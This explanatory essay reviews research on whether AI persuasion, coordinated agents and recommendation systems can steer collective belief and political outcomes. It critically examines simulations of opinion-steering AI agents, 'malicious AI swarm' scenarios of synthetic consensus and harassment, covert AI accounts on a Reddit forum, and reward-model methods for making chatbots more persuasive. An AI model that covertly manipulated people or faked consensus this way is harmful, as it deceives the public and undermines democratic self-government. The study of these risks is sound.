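# Can social reality be programmed? AI persuasion, lobbying and recommendation systems in democratic politics

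## What would it mean to program social reality?

Social reality is the set of facts that hold because enough people believe or accept them, such as who counts as the legitimate president, what behaviour is normal and what the public wants. Governments, parties, churches and advertisers have long tried to shape these facts. Researchers now debate whether artificial intelligence (AI) will let a few actors determine what a population believes and what its government decides.

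The debate concerns several technologies. Large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that write and converse. An AI agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to carry out a task over many steps, such as running a social media account. Recommendation systems choose and order what each user of a platform sees, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or answer. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) warned that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future, but it also cautioned against overestimating how precisely anyone can control the spread of an idea.

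### Facts that rest on belief

Money is the standard example. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle contrasted a twenty-euro note with a pocket knife. The knife cuts because of its physical structure, while the note can buy lunch only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle called this kind of role a "status function" and gave its general form as "X counts as Y in context C": a piece of paper (X) counts as twenty euros (Y) in the euro area (C). These rules can build on one another: certain sounds count as a sentence, some sentences count as a promise, some promises count as a contract, and so on up to marriages and presidencies. Each status brings powers and duties, so changing what people accept also changes who may do what.

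A fact that depends on belief can still be hard to change. In *The Social Construction of Reality*, the sociologists Berger and Luckmann (1966) imagined two people who invent an arrangement between themselves and can alter or abolish it whenever they like. Their children, who never saw anyone make it, experience it much as they experience nature, as simply how things are done. By then the arrangement has a history and influences how people behave. A currency or a constitution has generations of such habit behind it.

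Expectations about the near future can be far more fragile. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told the story of a solvent bank in 1932. A false rumour of insolvency led some depositors to withdraw their money, the queue alarmed others, and the withdrawals ruined the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also described the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true. (A confident forecast that a candidate will win easily might keep some of her supporters at home.) He doubted that mass propaganda or education could dissolve something as deep-rooted as racial prejudice, so the bank is not a good model for every belief.

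Beliefs about electability can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that most members of a party would like a candidate as president but think other voters will reject her. They back somebody else, she loses, and her defeat looks like proof that she could not have won. Stanford News (2022) described this "electability trap" in its account of *Pragmatic bias impedes women's access to political leadership*, a set of six studies of the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in the United States. In one survey of 984 likely primary voters, 76% thought a woman would find it harder than a man to beat Donald Trump. Among US voters in general, 52.5% described themselves as very or extremely ready for a woman president, but only 15.7% thought most Americans were that ready.

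The same pattern appears outside that election. In *The Preference-Expectation Gap in Support for Female Candidates* (Kato, Lu and Endo, 2025), Japanese participants chose between invented candidates. On average, they picked women as the more desirable candidates and men as the more likely winners. The pattern also extends beyond voting. Regina Bateson's *Strategic Discrimination* (2020) describes people who withhold support from a candidate because they expect others to withhold their money, time or votes. Collective belief, the distribution of opinions on a question across a population, therefore includes people's opinions about what others believe. An operator who changed only what voters believe about each other's views could make a candidate lose even if most voters preferred that candidate.

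### Persuasion, manipulation, lobbying and ranking

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes people's attitudes, beliefs or actions by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both and calls the reason-giving kind "rational persuasion". It defines manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on that framework and offers the test that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

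Honest persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence but also shames the client about their body. Honest reasons can also do harm if the listener lacks a fact that would change the conclusion. Many experiments measure only how far an opinion moved, not whether good evidence or a trick moved it.

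Lobbying targets lawmakers and officials. It can change a decision without changing public opinion, because the lobbyist supplies an argument, a draft amendment or an impression of what constituents want. That impression is itself part of social reality. A legislator who receives ten thousand letters has to guess how many people they represent.

Ranking can influence people without presenting an argument. A company may tune its recommendation system for time spent on the site and have no political aim, but the order of posts still affects which claims a person sees and how popular each one appears. Popularity can also be faked. Observers believe the Chinese government enlists people to post favourable comments in bulk, and Burtell and Woodside, who cite this example, expect automation to make such work much cheaper.

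### What "programmable" adds to "influenceable"

Upton Sinclair wrote the novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded food safety standards instead. Burtell and Woodside use the case to show that authors cannot control how their ideas are taken up. It also illustrates the difference between influence and programming, because the book had a large effect on American opinion but not the one Sinclair intended.

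To program an outcome, an actor has to pick the target in advance, say 55% support for a bill. The population has to respond predictably enough for the actor to plan. The actor also needs controls to adjust when the result falls short, such as the number, timing and stance of its messages. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses "programmable" in roughly this sense.

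Programmability comes in degrees. Someone who can reliably move support by one percentage point, in a chosen direction and at a chosen time, has more of it than someone who causes large swings in unpredictable directions. Even small, reliable shifts are hard to produce. In one of the pragmatic bias experiments, researchers told Democratic primary voters how many Americans were actually ready for a woman president. Participants raised their estimates of other people's readiness, but their own voting intentions barely changed. After that message failed, the researchers ran three more experiments, presenting evidence that women win general elections as often as men. This raised intentions to vote for a woman by about three percentage points. Apparently voters cared less about what others thought than about what others would do.

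### Four conditions and an invented election

For AI to program a political outcome, its messages must reach people, and people must accept them. The resulting change in their views must last until a vote or official decision, or spread to others who never saw the messages. It must then alter that vote or decision. If any of these conditions fails completely, the messages will not change the outcome.

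Political scientists have long distinguished reaching people from convincing them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention, a cost that most AI experiments leave out. Including it, they estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional campaigning, but judged the traditional methods much easier to scale. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general argument. Even *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) acknowledges that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades each of them. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), long chatbot conversations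 dense with information changed attitudes most, but it is unclear how many people would sit through one if they hadn't been recruited for a survey.

Lasting effects are harder to study than immediate ones. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can persist for up to a week. It also reports that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. Ordinary experiments may therefore be unable to settle whether small nudges accumulate over months. People can also warm to a policy without changing which party they vote for.

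This example uses invented numbers to show how the conditions combine. Two candidates compete for 1,000,000 voters, all of whom vote. A campaign reaches 60% of them, and 2% of those 600,000 people, or 12,000, switch to its candidate. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 24,000 votes. If half the effect fades before election day, 6,000 switches remain and the margin changes by 12,000.

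Suppose the campaign's candidate would otherwise have lost by 510,000 votes to 490,000. If none of the effect fades, she wins by 502,000 to 498,000. If half of it fades, she loses by 504,000 to 496,000. Whether the same 2% changes the result therefore depends on how much of the effect lasts. If the campaign instead had a message three times as persuasive that reached a tenth as many people, 6% of 60,000 voters would switch. Those 3,600 voters would move the margin by 7,200, and she would still lose.

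### How researchers measure the effects

Most evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants a message or conversation and then question them about it, usually right away. Chen and colleagues, for example, assigned 5,198 online participants to watch an unrelated video, watch a teacher argue for a pro-immigration policy, or chat with an AI that argued for it. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' average answers is good evidence that the treatment caused it. But survey experiments guarantee that the message reaches participants. Field experiments also assign the treatment at random, but they test it in ordinary or near-ordinary use, where participants can ignore it or never come across it. A small effect in the field may mean that the message was weak or that few people encountered it, so a good field study reports how many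 did as well as the effect.

The size of an effect depends on the scale used to measure it. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists opinion measures that range from yes or no to five steps between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" and the 0-to-10 scale of the European Social Survey. For yes-or-no answers, researchers report percentage points. A rise in support from 40% to 42% is two percentage points, though it is also a 5% increase in the number of supporters. For graded answers, they report the change in the average. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first study moved participants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and a little over half of that effect, 0.206 points, remained five weeks later. An average can rise without any new supporters if many people move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree".

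To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. In the three pragmatic bias experiments that raised voting intentions, the effects were between 0.14 and 0.25 standard deviations.

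In field experiments, the intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone whom the researchers assigned to a treatment, including people it never reached. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for instance, only 60% of the treatment group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot raised its assigned topic, and the intent-to-treat effect includes the other 40% in the average. In the invented election, the effect is 2 percentage points among the voters reached and 1.2 percentage points across all voters, and the election result depends on the effect across all voters.

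Economists sometimes estimate a "persuasion rate", the share of people persuaded among those who met the message and did not already agree with it. They divide the overall change by the share of people exposed, and then by the share who did not already agree. For the invented election this gives 0.012 ÷ 0.6 ÷ 0.51, or about 3.9%. The result depends on the guess about exposure. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, estimates a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone, and about 9.45% if it reached only a tenth as many people.

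## Can coordinated AI agents steer what a group believes?

The most direct evidence that belief can be programmed comes from a simulation by He and colleagues. They created an artificial online discussion, added AI agents that all argued for the same side, and measured how far the other participants' views shifted. Human campaigners have limited attention and motivation, and they struggle to coordinate. He and colleagues argue that AI agents largely escape these limits, so influencing a population becomes an engineering problem. They present their results as a proof of concept.

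### Eighty agents in an artificial forum

The main experiment simulates 200 ordinary people. Each is a language model with the profile of a Reddit user from SPINOS, a dataset that tracks users' stances over time. The profile gives the model a starting stance (for, against or unclear) and a score for how much that user's stance varied. A user who always took the same side scores zero, and the simulation treats higher scorers as easier to persuade. Another 80 participants are AI agents that never change position and argue against whatever most of the simulated people believed at the start.

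The participants read recent posts and reply to them over 50 rounds. A language model labels the stance of every post, and these labels are the measure of belief. The simulation therefore records what participants write, which may differ from what a real person believes.

He and colleagues ran the discussion on four topics, with and without the agents. The table shows the simulated people's final positions, first without the agents and then with them.

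| Topic | Agents' side | For | Unclear | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 89.4% → 58.8% | 8.5% → 6.0% | 2.0% → 35.2% |
| Abortion | Against | 84.5% → 76.0% | 8.0% → 4.0% | 7.5% → 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 79.5% → 75.5% | 20.5% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% → 29.5% | 81.0% → 69.5% | 11.0% → 1.0% |

Opposition to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points, and support fell by almost as much. Opposition to abortion rose by 12.5 points. On feminism the agents gained half a point, which is one simulated person out of 200, though a few supporters moved into the unclear group. Brexit differed in that most of the simulated people took no clear stance even without the agents. Support for it rose by 21.5 points, and He and colleagues conclude that uncommitted people are especially easy to persuade. But "unclear" only means that a post revealed no stance,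 and someone with firm views can write a vague post.

The paper attributes the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which it calls weak on capitalism and strong on feminism, but its own figures contradict this. Without the agents, capitalism had the largest majority of the four topics, yet opinion on it moved the most. Feminism had a smaller majority, and opinion hardly moved. Some other difference between the topics may be responsible, perhaps how often those users had changed their minds before.

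The researchers concede that effects depend so heavily on the topic that designing a campaign "remains trial-and-error". This is hard to reconcile with calling beliefs programmable, because an operator who wants to program an outcome needs to know in advance what effect a campaign will have.

It is also hard to tell how much of each difference is due to chance. The paper does not state how many times the researchers ran each condition, or which language model simulated the people. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of people out of 200 (for capitalism, out of 199), which suggests a single run per condition.

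### Number, reach and withdrawal

He and colleagues then varied the number of agents and how often they posted, using the abortion topic. Five or 20 agents among 200 people had no detectable effect. An effect appeared at 40 agents and grew at 80 and 160. When 80 agents posted only every eighth round, opinion ended up close to where it would have been without them.

Another test put a single agent among 50 people and varied how many of them could see its posts. The share of people who ended up against was 10.4% when nobody could see the posts, 23.4% when half could, and 42.9% when everyone could. The single agent moved opinion by up to 32.5 points. In the larger group, 20 agents moved nobody and 80 agents moved opinion by 12.5 points.

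These results are consistent only if exposure matters much more than the number of accounts. In a crowded discussion, readers may overlook the posts of 20 agents among those of 200 people, but they won't overlook an agent whom everybody reads. The single agent was one among 50, so its effect undercuts the paper's claim that fewer than one agent per 20 people cannot shift beliefs. The importance of exposure also limits outside operators, who can choose how many accounts to run but have less control over who sees them, because the platform largely decides that.

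He et al. tested whether the effect outlasts the agents by removing all 80 at round 10, 20 or 30 and letting the discussion continue to round 50. Removal at round 10 left opposition one point higher than with no agents, and removal at round 30 left it 5.5 points higher. The paper calls the second result "statistically equivalent" to keeping the agents until the end. Yet in the main experiment, which had the same topic and the same numbers of people and agents, keeping them until the end raised opposition by 12.5 points. Either more than half of the effect disappeared after removal, or the same set-up produced 12.5 points on one occasion and about 5.5 on another, in which case the results vary too much between runs to support fine comparisons.

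Removal at round 10 also left 40 rounds for the effect to fade, while removal at round 30 left only 20. He and colleagues infer that beliefs become self-sustaining after a certain point, but the results would look much the same if the effect were fading slowly and the simulation ended before it was gone.

### Four obstacles to detection

The paper names four properties that it argues make this kind of steering hard to detect and resist. One of them, "indistinguishability", means that the agents' posts read like human ones. The paper cites earlier research in which people identified AI text with 50 to 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. Its own simulation adds little on this point, because it did not test whether human readers could spot an agent. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) offers better evidence from a real forum. It analyses the comments of 34 covert AI accounts on ChangeMyView,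 a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months, and the researchers running them told the moderators only after the experiment had ended.

"Persistence" means that a shift can outlast the agents, so they may be gone by the time anyone investigates. This claim rests on the withdrawal test, which is doubtful. "Contextuality" means that the same agents have very different effects on different topics, so a detection method that works for one debate may fail in another. This variation hampers the attacker just as much. "Configurability" means that an operator can adjust many settings. A few very active agents might produce the same shift as many quiet ones, so investigators can't tell from the shift alone how someone caused it.

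### How closely do simulated people resemble real ones?

The simulation depends on language models changing stance roughly as people do. He and colleagues checked part of this by testing whether the models started with the same stance as the real users they simulated. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, models given user profiles scored 0.68, against 0.39 for models without them. The profiles helped, but many simulated people still began with the wrong stance.

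*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated discussions with real ones. The researchers put 2,788 people in the United States into groups of four to discuss controversial topics, and asked them to rate their private opinions on a six-point scale before and after. They then gave language models the same people's demographic details and opening opinions, and had these "digital twins" hold the discussions. In the groups set aside for testing, the spread (standard deviation) of private opinions shrank by 0.10 points among the humans and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

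The twins' opinions also moved too far towards those of whomever they had just talked to. One participant who distrusted the mainstream news was still calling it biased in the last round, but that person's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Further training on human conversations removed most of the excess agreement, though the twins still differed from people in how they updated their opinions.

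In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small language models also held very similar positions after three rounds of debate, although they weren't told to seek agreement. Across 362 debates, their final positions averaged 0.88 on a scale where higher values mean closer agreement. Starnini and colleagues report that language models can reproduce the general pattern of results from many human experiments, but often exaggerate the size of the effects. The models also tend to understate how much people within the same group differ.

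This bias probably inflates the effect of the AI agents, because simulated participants who are too easily swayed will also be swayed by the agents. It could sometimes hide an effect too, because models that conform too readily to the majority may not respond to a few dissenting agents who would have influenced some real people. The feminism run without agents looks suspicious because none of the 200 simulated Reddit users ended up opposed, which would be surprising on the real Reddit. The direction of the paper's results is plausible, but they don't justify expecting an effect of 33 points on a real forum.

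### Why the model's assumptions decide the result

A very small model shows how much depends on the rule by which people update their opinions. Let x(t) be the average support for a policy among ordinary people in round t, from 0 (none) to 1 (everyone). Let x0 be the support at the start and s the stance of the agents, who never change. In each round:

x(t+1) = a·x0 + b·x(t) + c·s, where a + b + c = 1

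The weight a measures how strongly people hold to their original opinion, perhaps because of their interests or upbringing. The weight b applies to current opinion, and c to the agents.

Suppose support starts at 0.40, the agents push for full support (s = 1), and the weights are a = 0.5, b = 0.45 and c = 0.05. After one round, support is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43. After two rounds it is about 0.444, and it eventually settles near 0.455, even if the agents keep posting.

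Opinion settles at (a·x0 + c·s) ÷ (a + c). The weight b does not appear in this formula, so it affects how fast opinion moves but not where it stops. How far opinion moves toward the agents' position depends on the strength of their pull relative to people's attachment to their original views. Here the attachment is ten times as strong as the pull, so the agents move opinion one-eleventh of the way from 0.40 to 1. If they leave and their weight passes to current opinion, so that a and b are both 0.5, the gap between current opinion and the original 0.40 halves every round. After five rounds, support is back to about 0.402.

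If a is zero and b is 0.95, with the agents unchanged, support rises to 0.64 after 10 rounds, 0.87 after 30 and 0.95 after 50, and continues towards 1. If the agents leave, opinion stays where it is because nothing pulls it back. The agents now control the outcome completely, with the same weight as before, because one assumption about everybody else has changed.

Both versions simplify well-known models, which Starnini and colleagues review. In the DeGroot model of 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. If influence can travel between any two members of the group, they always end in agreement. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, each person also remains partly attached to a fixed opinion, so disagreement can last indefinitely. Setting a to zero gives the DeGroot model. The agents of He and colleagues are what researchers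 in this field call "zealots", participants who never change their minds.

For political opinions, a is probably well above zero. When Chuang and colleagues fitted a DeGroot model to their discussions, the model narrowed the spread of publicly stated opinions by 0.37 points, compared with 0.08 in the human groups. In a 2015 experiment that Starnini and colleagues describe, people stated an opinion, saw someone else's and could then revise their own. Most often they kept their opinion, less often they compromised, and least often they adopted the other person's. The chatbot experiment in which a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks also suggests that people drift at least partway back to their original opinions. But on a question they have never considered, they may have little prior opinion to return to.

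Another assumption concerns how influence grows with the number of voices. The chance of switching might be proportional to y^α, where y is the share of people around you who hold the opposing view. If α is 1, the chance when a fifth of them hold it is 0.2 times the chance when all of them do. If α is 0.5, the ratio is about 0.45, so a small minority has considerable influence. If α is 2, the ratio is 0.04, so a minority has little influence until it looks like a majority.

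Experiments support both patterns. According to Starnini and colleagues, the studies that found values of α below 1 typically used participants without strong prior opinions, while those that found values above 1 tested people who already held a view. A small group of agents might therefore shift opinion more easily on an obscure regulation than on abortion. But low values of α also limit what the operator can achieve, because they protect every minority. In one such model, no number of zealots on one side can bring the whole population into agreement.

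Rivals also make the operator's task harder. In the voter model, where each person copies a randomly chosen neighbour, equal numbers of zealots (people who never change their opinion) on both sides keep opinion near an even split. A small number of zealots is enough to prevent a solid majority, however large the population. Two competing campaigns could therefore each influence opinion without either getting the result it wanted.

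### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

The simulation treats agents as participants in an argument, but *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with how many participants there seem to be. The *Science* article, by 22 researchers from several fields, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts could be detected because they repeated the same text on rigid schedules, whereas a swarm can give every account its own voice and habits.

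Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of AI agents could produce a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement. Accounts in separate communities make the same claim, each in the language of its own community, and approve of one another's posts. A reader sees the same claim from people who seem to have nothing in common and takes this as a sign that many have reached it independently. The reader's own opinion then shifts, because people often follow what their peers appear to think more than they follow evidence. If the reader repeats the claim, it has support from a real person as well as from the fake accounts.

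Agreement is informative when people form their judgments independently. Suppose nine people judge a yes-or-no question separately, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. If one operator writes all nine answers, they carry no more information than a single answer, and a reader who thinks they came from nine people will trust them too much.

A swarm could also create apparent agreement by silencing people. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of invented personas harassing a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. The remaining discussion then looks more united than the public is. In their most extreme case, a swarm spreads doubts about courts and electoral commissions, eroding trust until postponing an election seems acceptable. The authority of these institutions is a social fact in Searle's sense,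 so they would lose authority if people stopped believing in it.

The article is an argument about what could happen, and Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They suggest that AI could remove some limits of human-run campaigns, partly by mapping social networks to find receptive communities. This mapping would help only if the accounts then reached people outside the small group that already reads such material. They also expect some people to retreat to smaller communities or verified news outlets. Platforms have a commercial reason to act before fake accounts drive users away.

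As awareness of swarms grows, readers who suspect that half the accounts are fake will discount a false consensus, but they may discount a genuine one too. According to the article, some operators might even welcome exposure, because it spreads confusion and lets people discredit real opponents by calling them bots. General distrust could seriously damage a democracy, but it would be of little use to someone trying to win majority support for a particular bill.

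Real campaigns may not fit the definition of an AI swarm neatly. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, predicts hybrids in which automated accounts work alongside political strategists, influencers and speakers of local languages. It recommends rating how swarm-like an operation is on a scale, and testing when such activity becomes influential.

### How real people respond to faked majorities

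In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a staged majority by having them answer an obvious question after several others had all given the same wrong answer. Both the size of the majority and its unanimity mattered. Starnini and colleagues recount that a single dissenter could drastically weaken the majority's influence. A false consensus online may be similarly fragile wherever one genuine objector remains visible.

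In a 2017 Twitter experiment described by Starnini and colleagues, Mønsted and co-workers used automated accounts to control how many different accounts exposed users to a hashtag. A model in which users adopted the hashtag once enough accounts had exposed them to it explained the results better than one in which each exposure worked separately. This is consistent with the idea that people respond to apparent agreement among several sources, although using a hashtag demands much less of a person than changing a political opinion. Automated messaging can also backfire. In a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, conservatives became more conservative after a bot showed them liberal content. Such backfiring is far from universal, and researchers still struggle to predict when it will occur.

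Researchers have only begun to run experiments that mix people with modern AI agents. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged participants in networks of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than all-human networks. The researchers call these findings preliminary, but they show that adding AI participants does not always increase polarization.

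*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. Each group played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Without agents, the final descriptions had an average similarity of 0.695. Three agents raised similarity by 8%. Eight agents lowered it by 23% and 12 lowered it by 14.5%, but with 18 agents it recovered to 0.725. In groups with eight or more agents, the humans moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs.

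He and colleagues reported that, past a threshold, each increase in the number of agents brought a predictable gain. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a less steady pattern with real people: adding agents first helped the group agree, then disrupted it, then produced agreement on the agents' terms. The agents gained influence by starting with similar descriptions and sticking to them, even though they had no common cause to promote. When the agents in the eight-agent groups were told to stick to their descriptions more firmly, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' ideas had more weight in the agreement that remained. An operator who used this method to gain influence over the content would also have left the group more divided.

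The game favours the agents because nobody arrives with a lifelong opinion about an abstract shape, so the value of a in the equation above is close to zero. Even so, in groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they believed it came from an AI. In groups with 18 agents, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed, although each of these groups contained only six people. Those participants used the final description even though they agreed with it less than participants in groups with few agents did. A convention can hold even when a group's members do not much like it, as long as each of them expects the others to follow it.

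## How persuasive is a conversation with an AI?

A chatbot talking to one person persuades through its arguments, whereas AI agents in a crowd work partly by changing what people think others believe. The evidence on one-to-one conversations is also much better, because researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of real people. In the largest experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes moved opinions on policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions about US presidential candidates moved much less, and most of the effect on policy opinions had disappeared some months later.

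Most of these survey experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, exchange typed messages with a chatbot, and then rate the statement again. The chatbot has a system prompt (standing instructions that users normally do not see) to argue for the statement. A control group usually chats about something unrelated.

Another limit of these experiments is that the researchers paid people to hold the conversation. In the largest one, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, and they stayed for seven on average, so many of them seem to have been interested. But they had already signed up for a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found very little change when a chatbot had to bring up politics during ordinary use.

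### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest experiment appears in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and colleagues. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models, their training and their instructions to see which changes made the models more persuasive.

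Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by about 10 points, while reading a 200-word message written by the same model moved them by about 7. Larger models were also more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, could affect persuasiveness more than size does. Two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

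The researchers also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. A second method used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older release of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A company that controls a leading model may therefore have an edge in persuasion, but it would have difficulty keeping others from getting close.

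The models were also more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two other strategies did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

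Personalisation had little effect, although many people feared it most. The fear was understandable because language models could take over the laborious work of profiling people and writing a separate message for each, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) explains. But when Hackenburg's team gave models the participant's opening opinion and reasons, or trained them on data that included age, ideology and party, persuasion rose by only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These experiments tested the wording of arguments, and a campaign could still use personal data to choose whom to contact and about what.

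The value of conversation is less certain than it appears from the UK figures. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. In a second study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost exactly as persuasive, averaged over three issues, as a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. A chatbot may therefore be more persuasive than a page of text but no more persuasive than a professionally made video, which also takes less of the voter's time.

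### Opinions about candidates

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a *Nature* experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was told to be polite, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the voter's stated preferences. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

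The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, about four times the usual effect of political advertisements, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants according to Scientific American. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported that opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. Chatbots also produced double-digit shifts in opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

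Part of this pattern fits the previous section's opinion model, in which people's attachment to their original view limits how far anyone can move them. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier but not thought hard about psychedelics. The model does not obviously explain why Canadians and Poles moved further than Americans.

David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, said the shifts were large enough to sway a significant share of voting decisions. Whether they were depends on how many of the voters who shifted had started near the middle of the scale. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the targets of a covert campaign would not be told.

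### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Political campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so it matters whether a chatbot does the job better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, another team led by Hackenburg compared human and AI persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people in the UK, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI partners were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

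The weakest human group was ordinary people recruited online. A stronger group was made up of roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

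| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the experiments with recruits and debaters, no individual was reliably more persuasive than the AI, so the AI's lead did not come from a few weak opponents lowering the human average. Of the people in this study who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

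The setting suited the AI in some respects. Canvassers, who normally speak to people, had to type. The software blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, so human persuaders could not paste in arguments they had prepared. All the pairs were strangers, whereas people often discuss politics with somebody they know and trust.

### A large amount of information, delivered fast

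The elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and his colleagues suspected that these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead, and they tested this by improving the humans and slowing down the AI.

Researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

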